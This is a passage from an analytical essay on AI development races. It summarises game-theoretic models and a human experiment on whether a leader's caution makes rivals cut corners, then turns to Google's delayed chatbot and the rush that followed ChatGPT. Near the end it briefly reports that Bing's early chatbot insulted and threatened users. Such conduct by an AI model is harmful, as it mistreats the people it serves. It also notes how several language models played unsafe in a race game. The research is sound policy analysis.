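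Fudenberg and Koh prove that no equilibrium takes the race past the point at which a firm that is level with its rival would stop even if it believed the rival was about to stop for good. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it stop and have no reason to go on alone.

The lower bound is the point where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. The model assumes that a rival's progress never weakens a firm's incentive to advance, so the last firm still developing goes at least as far as the lower bound.

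In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms compete for shares of a growing market. Each firm's profit grows at a rate of 0.3 if both advance, but if only one advances from a level position, its profit initially grows at 0.8. The hazard starts at 0.2 and rises by about half with each unit of technology. The table applies their formulas to this case.

| What happens | Where development ends | Chance of disaster |
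|---|---|---|
| Both firms stop at the point that is best for them jointly | 1.01 | 22% |
| Lower bound | 1.91 | 44% |
| One firm stops at 1.01 and the other sees it | 2.34 | 54% |
| Upper bound | 3.47 | 78% |

Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which one firm stops first, and with these numbers it continues to the upper bound. Stopping at 1.01 instead would cut the chance of disaster from 78% to 54%, but the firm's rival would take most of the market, and the firm would earn only about half as much as it would by continuing. In other examples the two bounds are much closer. They can be 0.51 and 0.59 when better technology lowers production costs and the hazard is constant.

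A visible early stop loses the lead, but it doesn't make the rival go further. The rival stops at 2.34 because it has already won most of the market share it can win. If it had missed the stop and raced to 3.47 as planned, total risk would have been 78%. A secret stop would also lose the lead, so caution does not backfire in any of the three senses here.

Fudenberg and Koh conjecture that this could change if the second firm's technology also added to the hazard. If one firm stopped, the race would then be safer for the other firm, which might race for longer. Stopping would backfire in the sense that the rival would take more risk, but they haven't worked this out.

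### When a rival notices a stop late

Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. In their example, the hazard starts high enough that firms would stop at once if they could observe each other perfectly. Per unit of current profit, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping alone while the rival never notices is worth 0.74.

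If the rival takes more than 15 units of time on average to notice, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, although equilibria in which the firms stop still exist. If the average delay is shorter, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. At exactly 15 units, the rival has only a 1 in 16 chance of noticing before disaster. Such a small chance is enough because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever.

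Each firm would still rather stop second, since the firm that stops second ends up slightly ahead, so both may hold out for a while. The second firm's advantage grows only until it notices that the first has stopped, so more transparency makes holding out less rewarding and shortens the race in this version. When monitoring is fast, the expected distance that the race runs past the upper bound shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay in noticing a stop.

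The critical observation lag in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* arises because delay keeps firms from seeing that a rival has secretly started to race. In this case, delay instead keeps them from seeing that a rival has stopped, so a cautious firm gains by making its caution easy to see.

### When the rival may never stop

A firm may also fear that its rival will keep racing however great the danger. Fudenberg and Koh assume each firm has some probability of being this type, and they use "trust" to mean the belief that a rival is rational. A rational firm can then stop first and hope its rival notices and follows, or both firms can stop at a date they both expect.

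Faster news makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also makes stopping together harder to sustain, because each firm is tempted to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, and it loses less by waiting when that proof arrives sooner. In the same example, if the rival has in fact stopped, waiting for proof reduces a firm's payoff by 5.9 when news takes 4 units of time on average, and by 3.1 when it takes 1.

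These two effects create three zones of trust. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With medium trust, rational firms may stop at once or race until disaster, depending on what they expect of each other. With high trust, a firm does better by stopping first if the rival is likely enough to hold out forever, which limits how often two rational firms can race to disaster. The next table gives the boundaries between the zones, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas.

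| Average time until the rival notices a stop | Low trust: chance that the rival is rational is below | High trust: chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 8.7% | 17% |
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| 0 | 4.7% | 4.7% |

Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8.3% chance that the other is rational. If news takes 4 units of time to arrive, they are in the medium zone and may both stop at once. If better monitoring cuts the delay to 2 units or 1, they fall into the low zone and never stop. At half a unit, they reach the high zone. More transparency can therefore lengthen the race before it shortens it. If each firm puts the chance that the other is rational below 4.7%, no amount of transparency helps.

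The protection is weak just inside the high zone. With an 8.3% chance and a delay of half a unit, the model's upper limit on how often two rational firms race forever is 90%. With a 50% chance, the limit is below 1%, compared with 19% when the delay is 4 units, so greater transparency helps firms that already trust each other. But trust solves only the coordination problem, because disaster is still certain if either firm really is the type that never stops.

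In his newsletter *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) discusses the paper and describes this double effect of transparency. He concludes that any slowdown will need companies to share information about their development, along with tools for verifying what they share, and compares this to nuclear arms control. Such monitoring would have to go far enough, because the table shows that a scheme that moved the news from 4 units to 2 could do harm on its own.

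In this model, only a rational firm ever stops, so a firm that sees its rival stop can trust it. A real pause is weaker evidence, because a developer that intended to race on could also pause for a month if it thought its rival would then stop for good.

### Learning how wide the gap is

Firms can also be unsure how far ahead or behind they are. In the 2013 model, information raises risk partly because the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the model, and in their version publishing capabilities is more dangerous than keeping them private only in highly decisive races, where a small lead in performance greatly improves the odds of winning.

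When decisiveness, *m*, is close to zero, cutting safety hardly changes who wins, so no competitor does it, whatever they know about capabilities. Once risk is above zero, it rises with *m* if capabilities are unknown or each competitor knows only its own. If capabilities are public, risk is higher in a fully decisive race than in one settled by luck, but it may not rise with every increase in *m*. The race is always at least as safe when competitors know nobody's capability as when each knows only its own.

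Those are averages over many possible gaps, while the next table covers specific gaps that both sides know. Its figures use Emery-Xu and colleagues' formulas with an enmity of 0.9, but they don't appear in the paper. A side with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 55% of the time when *m* is 2, 62% when it is 5, and 73% when it is 10.

| Capability gap | Total risk, *m* = 2 | Total risk, *m* = 5 | Total risk, *m* = 10 |
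|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 56% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 41% | 53% |
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 9% |

In the two more decisive races, learning that the gap is wide makes a great difference, almost entirely because the leader becomes more careful. At an *m* of 10, the leader's safety level rises from 0.22 when the two are even to 0.99 when the gap is 1, while the follower's stays at about 0.2. The follower has little chance of winning safely, so it loses little by taking risks, and at an *m* of 5 it becomes less careful as the gap widens.

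Evidence that the leader is far ahead therefore reassures the leader more than it restrains the follower. When luck matters most (*m* = 2), this evidence slightly raises total risk, because two evenly matched rivals are both fully safe, but a follower that knows it is behind cuts its safety level to between 0.7 and 0.85.

The total also depends on whose system can cause a disaster. If both sides' safety counts equally, each side has less control over the outcome and takes less care. With an enmity of 0.9, sides that don't know their capabilities choose 55% of the safety level they would choose if only the winner's system mattered, as long as that level is below the maximum.

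Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with past arms races. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might have held back if the Soviets had proved their claims. This is speculative, and under their own formulas, a follower that knows it is far behind has little reason to be careful.

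Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as their example of decisiveness. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. As the estimates converged, the United States spent heavily and went ahead with its first test despite Edward Teller's fear that it might ignite the atmosphere. The Second World War was also a strong reason for haste, so the episode can't show how much of the haste was due to decisiveness. In a summary of their paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues advise readers not to change their minds too much because of any one model, including theirs.

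### What a follower can infer from a delay

A follower that sees the leader delay has at least three explanations to consider. The leader may have run into trouble that the follower doesn't share. It may be so far ahead that it can wait without losing its lead. Or it may have found a danger that also exists in the follower's system.

The first explanation narrows the effective gap, which in a decisive race is a reason to cut safety. The second worsens the follower's prospects, but as the formulas above show, the follower may keep gambling. It would give up only if gambling were almost useless or if racing itself had large downsides.

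Greater danger usually gives firms more reason to hold back. In the market-share example from *Racing to Ruin*, suppose the true hazard is twice what the firms believe. If they race to the upper bound based on their mistaken belief, which is 3.47, the chance of disaster is 95%. If one firm's discovery corrects both firms' beliefs, the upper bound falls to 1.73, and the chance of disaster at that point is 63%.

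That holds if the danger ends when development ends. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a hazard that persists after everyone has stopped. A firm then stops when the growth rate of its profit is no higher than

(rate at which the hazard is rising) / (discount rate + current hazard).

Suppose a firm's profit would grow at 0.08, its discount rate is 0.1, and the hazard rises at 0.02 per unit. If the current hazard is 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.1, which is above 0.08, so the firm stops. If the firm learns that the current hazard is actually 0.3, the right-hand side falls to 0.05 and the firm continues. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. A race could therefore last longer if firms learn that existing systems are already dangerous, but it would be shorter if they learn that the next step is dangerous.

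Economists have studied similar inferences in ordinary research races. *Competitive experimentation with private information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2010) models two firms that each have private evidence about how soon an invention will arrive, and see only whether the other has quit. A rival's exit removes a competitor but is also bad news about the invention, so the remaining firm may quit almost immediately. *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) finds that firms wait for more evidence when bad news is more likely to be private, since a firm that invests first knows that its rival held back, possibly because of such news. In this model the project has the same value for both firms, so a rival's hesitation is more informative than it would be between two unrelated AI systems.

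### A warning that also reveals progress

A leader can explain its delay by publishing evidence of the danger, but a dangerous capability is often also a sign of progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can issue a verified warning. Defenders respond by fixing vulnerabilities, while a rival decides whether to speed up its research. The rival believes the warning and knows that advanced laboratories are more likely to find such dangers.

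In Ding's example, the rival gains 4 by speeding up if the laboratory is advanced but still catchable, and loses 6 otherwise. Speeding up is therefore worthwhile only if the laboratory is at least 60% likely to be advanced. If every laboratory that found a danger published a warning, the rival would speed up after each one, because 70% of those laboratories are advanced.

Advanced laboratories lose more than others when a rival chases them, so fewer of them publish warnings: 18%, compared with 28% of other laboratories. This lowers the chance that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory to 60%, the point at which the rival is indifferent between speeding up and not. The rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. The warnings therefore lead the rival to take more risk, but total accident risk still falls by 0.02 percentage points because defenders fix the vulnerabilities.

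Ding proves that warnings always lower total risk if a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would harm it too. Such a laboratory would warn only if the defenders' work helped it more than being chased hurt it. With other rewards, such as publicity or a subsidy, warnings may not lower total risk. In the example, raising the laboratory's return from a warning from 4 to 7 makes the rival speed up every time, and warnings then raise total risk by 0.08 percentage points.

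When Ding adds a confidential channel to defenders that lowers accident risk by two-thirds as much as a public warning does, the rival speeds up after 8% of public warnings instead of 61%, because some advanced laboratories report in private. If the leader is too far ahead to catch, evidence of its progress discourages the rival rather than making it speed up.

### One delay, two followers

The following example uses invented numbers to show how two followers can respond in opposite ways to the same delay. Follower A's system is designed much like the leader's. Follower B's system has a different design, and Follower B's own tests have found nothing alarming. Each must decide whether to rush its release. The arrows show how the delay changes their beliefs.

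| Leader's situation | Chance that it delays | A's belief | B's belief | Value of rushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has a setback of its own | 50% | 30% → 37.5% | 30% → 44% | +10 |
| It is far ahead | 25% | 60% → 37.5% | 68% → 50% | −5 |
| It has found a danger the follower shares | 100% | 10% → 25% | 2% → 6% | −20 |
| **Expected value of rushing** | | **−2.0 → −3.1** | **−0.8 → +0.7** | |

Follower A updates its beliefs using Bayes' rule. It multiplies its initial belief in each situation by the chance of a delay in that situation, which gives 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10. Dividing each by their sum, 0.40, gives the new beliefs of 37.5%, 37.5% and 25%.

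Neither follower would have rushed before the delay. Afterwards, A is even more reluctant to rush, because the chance of a shared danger has risen to a quarter. For B, that chance is still small, and the delay mainly makes it more likely that the leader is in trouble, so B rushes.

The difference comes from what each follower already knew about its own system. Awaya and Krishna (2019) find something similar in a race between an established firm and a startup. The established firm knows more about whether an innovation is feasible, so it has less incentive to learn from its rival, and the startup can win more often. B's test results likewise give it a reason to discount the leader's delay, which is a mistake if the tests missed something. Choi and colleagues point out that many AI systems derive from a small number of underlying models and may inherit the same flaws, so B's design may be less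 independent than B believes.

B would hold back again if it put the chance of a shared danger above about 9%. The leader might raise B's estimate above that level by publishing a test for the danger that B could run on its own system. Announcing a danger would be less convincing, because a leader with an ordinary setback also has a reason to announce one. If A learned that the only possible explanations were the leader's trouble and its long lead, A would think them equally likely and would also rush.

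## An experiment in which players see whether their rival chose safety

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed how people respond to a rival's safety choices, whereas the race models are used to calculate a follower's best response to a leader's caution, given its payoffs. Pairs of online participants played a short race for small sums of money, and after every round each player saw whether the other had developed safely. On average, players acted more safely after their rival had a safe round than after an unsafe one. The results are much less clear for players who were behind.

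### The model behind the experiment

The game comes from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which models a race of many rounds. A team that develops safely in a round pays a cost *c* and advances one step. A team that develops unsafely pays nothing and advances *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. In each round, the teams share a market benefit *b* in proportion to their speed. The first team to finish wins a prize *B*, or half of it in a tie. A team that always develops unsafely has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its earnings. If it develops unsafely only some of the time, the probability is proportionally lower.

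With *c* at 1, *b* at 4 and *s* at 1.5, two safe teams earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe teams earn 2 each. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the safe one earns 0.6. A team therefore earns 1.4 more per round by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, before counting the prize or the setback.

The model is evolutionary, which means that players don't calculate best responses. Each follows a fixed strategy, and strategies that earn more attract more imitators. Han and colleagues compare three:

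- Always safe.
- Always unsafe.
- Conditionally safe, which starts with a safe round and then copies whatever the rival did in the previous one.

To see which strategy tends to spread, they ask which of two earns more against an opponent equally likely to be using either. In a short race, where the prize dwarfs the earnings from each round, a safe player gets half the prize against another safe player and none of it against an unsafe one. An unsafe player gets the whole prize against a safe player and half against another unsafe one. It also finishes *s* times as fast, but keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − *p*. Safety therefore wins out only if

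1/2 > (3/2) × *s* × (1 − *p*), or *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

When *s* is 1.5, imitation leads the population to safety only if the risk of a setback is above 78%. But when the risk is above 1 − 1/*s*, or 33%, everyone would earn more if all teams were safe. Between 33% and 78%, imitation therefore leads the whole population to a strategy that leaves it worse off. With five teams instead of two, the upper limit rises from 78% to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one reckless team.

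In a short race, a conditionally safe player does no better than an unconditionally safe one. It falls behind in the first round, and matching its rival's speed afterwards never closes the gap.

In a long race, neither the prize nor one bad round matters much. The table applies the formulas of Han and colleagues to the same numbers and gives the risk of a setback above which each statement holds.

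| Statement about a long race | Setback harms only the unsafe player | Setback harms both players equally |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe does better than always unsafe | 64% | 74% |
| Conditionally safe does better than always unsafe | 25% | 50% |
| A population of safe players earns more than a population of unsafe ones | 50% | 50% |

An always safe player gives up income to an unsafe rival in every round, while a conditionally safe player does so only once. Conditional safety therefore survives at much lower levels of risk. Part of this advantage comes from the formulas' generous assumption that only the always unsafe player can suffer the setback. The conditionally safe player is exempt, even though it copies its rival and so is unsafe in nearly every round. If it ran the same risk, its threshold would be 50% in the left-hand column too.

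Outside monitoring can make copying unnecessary. If unsafe developers had a 50% chance each round of being exposed and losing their customers, always choosing safety would do better than never choosing it, whatever the risk of a setback. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulated the race on networks and found much less unsafe development when a few well-connected players competed with many others than when everyone had the same number of competitors.

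### How one unsafe round exploits a safe rival

Fernández Domingos and Han kept these per-round payoffs and speeds but changed the ending. Their race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and each later round, it has a 20% chance of stopping, so it lasts nine rounds on average and players don't know which round will be the last. The player who has advanced further wins 100 units, and tied players get 50 each.

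The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything it earned in the race. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Tied players face the same kind of risk. The loser keeps its round earnings and faces no setback, however often it played unsafe.

Fernández Domingos and Han add a fourth strategy in their analysis of the game. This strategy opens with an unsafe round and then copies the rival. The next table gives expected payoffs under two of the caps, calculated from the game's rules and averaged over the possible lengths of the race.

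| Player's strategy | Rival's strategy | Player's payoff, 60% cap | Player's payoff, 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe opening, then copy | Always safe | 102 | 97 |
| Conditionally safe | Conditionally safe | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe opening, then copy | Conditionally safe | 62 | 47 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 27 | 7 |
| Conditionally safe | Always unsafe | 17 | 17 |

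A rival that always plays safe is very easy to exploit in this game. A player can get half a step ahead with one unsafe round, then play safe for the rest of the race and win with little risk. The rival's payoff drops from 59 to 8.6. Always playing safe is therefore not an equilibrium strategy under any of the three caps.

A conditionally safe rival responds to an unsafe opening by playing unsafe in the next round, and the two then alternate unsafe rounds. The opener has to play unsafe about half the time to stay level or half a step ahead, so its risk grows. With a 90% cap, this added risk makes opening unsafe a mistake, and conditionally safe is the only equilibrium among the four strategies. With a 60% cap, opening unsafe still brings a small gain, and the equilibria consist of the two strategies that start unsafe.

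The last two rows show a stranger reason for caution under the 90% cap. Against a rival who is always unsafe, a player does better by falling half a step behind and staying there (17) than by tying and facing the setback (7).

### What the participants chose

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 completed the experiment. The main regressions use 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs, from the second round onwards. Each participant acted as a company in a race for technological supremacy. In each round, the two players in a pair chose at the same time and then saw both choices. They could also see each other's progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

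The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected participants to play more safely under a 90% cap than under a 60% cap, but participants played unsafe in 56% of these later rounds under each cap. They also expected people's willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it did not.

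The experimenters added the third cap, 10%, after many participants had opened with an unsafe round and then played conditionally. Unsafe play was more common under this cap, at 64%. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the groups took part at different times and came from different places. South Africans made up 69% of the group with the 10% cap and 23% of the one with the 60% cap.

The evolutionary model also needed a lot of noise to fit. In its main setting, where players almost always copy the better strategy, it predicts unsafe play 99% of the time under the 10% cap, 98% under the 60% cap and 2% under the 90% cap. These predictions come from *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that includes both researchers. In the setting that best matches the participants, a player copies a strategy that earns 50 units more only 62% of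 the time. The model can reproduce the small difference between the groups, but this gives little reason to think that people were following its equilibria.

### The response to a rival's last move

All the findings about rivals and race position come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after their predictions had failed. Their fullest regression estimates how the odds of playing unsafe depend on both players' previous choices, the gap between them and the player's choice in the first round. (Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a 60% chance means odds of 1.5.)

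The clearest result is that, when the players were level and the player had just played safe, the odds of playing unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival as after a safe one. The coefficient is 0.607, with a standard error of 0.192, so the plausible range is about 1.3 to 2.7 times.

The effect of position is smaller and less certain. After a round in which both players had played safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of unsafe play by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, *p* = 0.048). When the model leaves out the first-round choice, the coefficient is −0.238 and no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.113).

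That estimate applies only when both players have just played safe, because the regression includes interaction terms that let the effect of position vary with the combination of last moves. Only the interaction between the player's own last move and the gap is statistically significant at the 5% level (0.466, *p* = 0.011). It is large enough to reverse the effect of position for a player who has just played unsafe.

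The next table shows the odds of playing unsafe in each case, as a multiple of the odds when the players are level and both have just played safe. Each multiple comes from adding up the coefficients for that case.

| Previous round | One step behind | Level | One step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 1.34 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | 1.98 | 1.84 | 1.70 |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
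| Both unsafe | 1.84 | 2.26 | 2.77 |

Players who are behind play unsafe more often than players who are ahead in the top two rows, but less often in the bottom two. The paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, therefore describes only players who had just played safe. In a regression without interaction terms, being ahead is associated with slightly more unsafe play overall (0.106 per step, *p* < 0.1).

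Falling behind may still have an effect, despite this result. Unsafe rounds put a player ahead, so the players in front include many who like playing unsafe and will do it again, which would hide some of the effect of falling behind. Pham and colleagues found that winners had played unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers, and they raise the same difficulty about races between language models. The effect of position grows a little when the regression accounts for each player's first move, as this explanation would predict. Only an experiment that assigned leads at random could separate the effect of falling behind from players' existing preference for unsafe play.

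The rival's last move has a similar problem. The experiment did not assign rivals' choices at random, and each choice depends on everything both players did before. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore describe their estimates as associations rather than causal effects.

### A player who is behind a rival that has just played safe

A follower that cuts corners to overtake a cautious leader corresponds to the cell of that table where the player is behind and both players have just played safe. The player's odds of turning unsafe are then 1.34 times what they would be if the players were level. If the rival had just played unsafe instead, the odds would be 1.98 times as high. Being behind pushes the player towards unsafe play, but players are still less likely to turn unsafe after seeing a safe rival than after seeing an unsafe one.

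The difference between a safe and an unsafe rival shrinks as the player falls further behind. In this regression, it would disappear at a deficit of about 2.8 steps. A player would fall that far behind only after at least six rounds of playing safe while the rival played unsafe.

A second regression in the supplement, which gives each pair its own baseline level of unsafe play, is less reassuring. The effect of the rival's last move falls to 0.282 (*p* = 0.057). Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered this type of model for testing risk preferences, but not for testing how players respond to rivals. The table compares the two regressions for a player who has just played safe. Each figure is the odds of unsafe play after an unsafe move by the rival, divided by the odds after a safe one, so a figure below 1 means that unsafe play was more likely after the rival played safe.

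| Player's position | Main regression | Regression with a baseline for each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.84 | 1.33 |
| Half a step behind | 1.65 | 1.09 |
| One step behind | 1.48 | 0.90 |

In the second regression, a player one step behind is slightly more likely to play unsafe after the rival plays safe than after the rival plays unsafe. This difference depends on an uncertain interaction term (0.392, *p* = 0.059), so it does not prove that followers take advantage of cautious leaders. The evidence that a rival's safe move discourages unsafe play looks solid for players who are level, but the effect is not established for players who are behind.

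Either regression's estimate could be biased. Some pairs play unsafe often for reasons other than imitation, such as two reckless people happening to meet, and this can make the main regression's estimate of how players respond to their rival too high. The other regression's estimate may be too low, because players who copy each other end up with similar rates of unsafe play, and the pair's baseline may absorb some of that influence.

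When a player is one step behind and its rival has just played safe, its odds of playing unsafe are lower if it also played unsafe in the previous round. Those odds are 0.70, about half those of a player in the same position who has just played safe. Some players may have cut corners briefly to catch up and then stopped, whereas a cautious leader would have most reason to fear a rival that cuts corners steadily.

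The experiment does not test whether caution backfires in any of the three senses, because no participant's caution was hidden from their rival. It compares how players respond to seeing a safe move with how they respond to seeing an unsafe one. To test whether caution backfires, researchers could pair people with a computer player that plays safe on a fixed schedule and show its choices to only half of them.

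### Differences between players

Averages may also hide a minority who exploit caution. Pham and colleagues grouped the human players by how they started and how they responded to the rival and to the gap. About 39% were cautious starters, and 50% started aggressively and tended to reciprocate. Only 5.6% were in a group labelled "reciprocal catch-up", which suggests a follower trying to close the gap. The groups overlap a good deal, so these shares are rough. Even a small share could matter in a race among several developers, where one reckless follower may be enough to cause a disaster.

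Individual decisions were hard to predict. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model on the human data. The rival's last move was the model's most useful input, accounting for 48% of its predictive weight, compared with 14% for the gap. But given one safe and one unsafe decision, the model distinguished them correctly only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### How far the game resembles an AI race

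The largest difference is that the risk in the experiment is private, so a rival's setback does not harm the other player. Participants therefore had no selfish reason to care whether the winner had been careful, whereas a follower in the model of Armstrong and colleagues has a motive to let a careful leader win. The restraint that followed a safe round must have come from something else, perhaps a habit of returning good behaviour or less pressure to keep up.

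If a disaster harmed both players, the missing motive would return, and a leader's caution might calm its rival more than it did here. But restraint would also protect a player less against a reckless rival, as the right-hand column of the first table shows. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

Private risk also gives a follower unusually little reason to play safe. A player who stays behind never faces a setback and earns 1.4 units more from each unsafe round than from a safe one, so someone who has given up on winning should play unsafe every time. Some followers may have played unsafe for this reason, not to overtake. In Stafford and colleagues' model, by contrast, a follower that gambles on an early deployment risks a disaster for itself as well as its rival.

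The stakes were small too. The prize of 100 units was worth £2, and the extra earnings from an unsafe round came to less than 3 pence. Participants also received a fixed £2 for about 20 minutes, so a setback could cost them a bonus but none of their own money. People may be more careful, or more competitive, when the prize is a large part of their wealth.

Companies also decide differently from the participants, who each made a quick choice between two buttons. A company's managers, investors and safety staff may disagree, it usually faces several rivals, and its decisions take months to show results. It can also explain its caution, make a public commitment or negotiate an agreement. The participants couldn't communicate, so a rival who saw a safe move learned only what the player had just done, not what the player intended to do next.

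Different players respond differently to a rival, even under the same rules and payoffs. Pham and colleagues gave the two-player game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 17% of the time and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for the human participants. The rival's last move was the best predictor of Claude Sonnet 5's next choice, as it was for people. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time when the cap was low and almost never when it was high, so its rival's caution could have little effect on its choices.

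## Two commercial races against a cautious leader: chatbots and self-driving cars

Google has twice been ahead in a technology that it was slow to sell. It had a capable chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its self-driving car project, now Waymo, was years ahead of Uber's when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018. There is little evidence that OpenAI or Uber took more risk because Google was careful, though both episodes look like cases of a follower cutting corners to overtake a careful leader.

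### Google's unreleased chatbot

In December 2022, with ChatGPT already hugely popular, Google employees asked at a company-wide meeting whether Google had missed its chance. Google had its own conversational model, LaMDA, but had not released it as a product. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, replied that Google had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. The company worried that the model would give plausible but badly wrong answers. Gizmodo reported that employees asked about losing ground to less cautious upstarts, and that the executives contrasted Google with small firms that had little to lose.

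Outsiders could see that Google had announced LaMDA without releasing it, but they could not easily tell why. The model might have been unsafe or unreliable, or Google might have seen no way to make money from it. Pichai and Dean gave their explanation only after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, so it can't have influenced OpenAI's decision to release.

Two of Google's leading AI researchers did not want to wait and had warned that chatbots were the future, but executives did not take their advice, according to Hummel in *The Dangers Of Google's A.I. Caution*.

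The executives' answer also suggests an explanation that doesn't involve a race. A chatbot that invented facts would embarrass Google far more than it would a start-up, because Google's search business depends on people trusting its results. The two companies could therefore have weighed the same flaws and made opposite decisions without either reacting to the other. In the race models, a safety level measures protection against a disaster that harms everyone, but Google's caution was at least partly meant to protect its own brand. A rival without such a brand had less reason to copy it.

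### What OpenAI and Microsoft were reacting to

Microsoft became interested in OpenAI because it feared its competitors' progress in AI. In a 2019 email headed "thoughts on OpenAI", its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told chief executive Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates that this progress had made him "very, very worried", as Confino (2024) reported. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that year and another $2 billion in 2021, both before ChatGPT existed, and announced in January 2023 that it would invest billions more, according to Fortune (2023). Scott was worried about how capable Microsoft's rivals were, and he would have had as much reason to worry if they had been careless.

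In February 2023, Microsoft announced a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot and opened it to people on a waiting list. Nadella said he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance". He seems to have expected the launch to make Google respond, and perhaps welcomed that. A follower counting on the leader's restraint would have had more reason to keep quiet.

A month later, the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace made the plainest argument for cutting corners. In an internal email reported by The New York Times, he called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry just then about problems that the company could fix later. He stressed the advantage of being first when the industry shifts to a new kind of technology. Google had already announced its own chatbot, Bard, by then, so he was urging speed against a rival that had also begun to move faster.

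The same report drew on internal documents and interviews with 15 current and former Microsoft and Google employees. It found that ChatGPT's surprising success had made both companies more willing to take risks with the ethical guidelines they had built up over the years. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players who were level with an unsafe rival responded in much the same way.

None of this shows why OpenAI released ChatGPT when it did. Google's delay left a gap in the market, and OpenAI would have filled it whether it was watching Google closely or simply had a product ready. If LaMDA had been a complete secret, OpenAI would probably have released ChatGPT anyway, and Google would still have lost its lead. On this evidence, Google's caution hurt Google but did not backfire in any of the three senses.

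### Google speeds up

The best-documented change in risk-taking after ChatGPT's release was at Google, the former leader. Google executives declared a "Code Red" in December 2022 to focus the company on AI. Two months later they announced Bard in a livestreamed presentation, in which the chatbot made a factual error. Fortune reported that Google lost $100 billion in market value after the demonstration. The fall shows how expensive a public mistake could be for Google, though some investors may also have been reacting to the new competition.

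In March, employees were still pressing Pichai about the project. *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023) reports that the head of Bard assured them it was "a collaborative A.I. service" and "not search". The exchange suggests that Google had not settled how a chatbot should fit alongside search, its main product. A chatbot that answers questions directly gives people less reason to click on search results and advertisements, which may also have made Google hesitate. A rival would have seen the same delay whatever the cause.

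Google became less cautious about products but stricter about publishing research. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* describes a quarterly meeting at which Dean announced limits on what researchers could publish. Papers could now need repeated, intense reviews by senior staff before they were approved. One employee who attended said, "OpenAI was beating us at our own game."

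As that complaint suggests, Google had helped its rivals more concretely by publishing its research. ChatGPT uses the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers described in a public paper in 2017. In Gan's model of two countries, this kind of copying is the follower's main source of early progress. Even if Google had released LaMDA a year earlier, OpenAI would still have had the transformer.

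The immediate harm from the rush was limited. Bing's chatbot insulted and threatened some early users and told a journalist that it loved him, and Microsoft soon restricted the length of conversations. Microsoft and Google later had trouble with other AI products. Axios' *Big tech companies trip in race to take AI mainstream* (2024) criticised Google's AI Overviews, which put generated answers in search results, and Microsoft's Recall, which takes frequent screenshots of a user's work. Microsoft had initially stored Recall's records unencrypted in an easily accessible database. Google, by contrast, had tested AI Overviews in public for months, but it expanded the feature even though the tests had shown accuracy problems all along.

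These failures embarrassed the companies and exposed users to false answers or privacy risks, but the companies could withdraw or repair the products. Google, which renamed Bard Gemini in 2024, also recovered and is again among the leading AI developers. Losing the lead is much more serious in the race models, where the first success usually ends the contest.

### Uber's race to catch Google's cars

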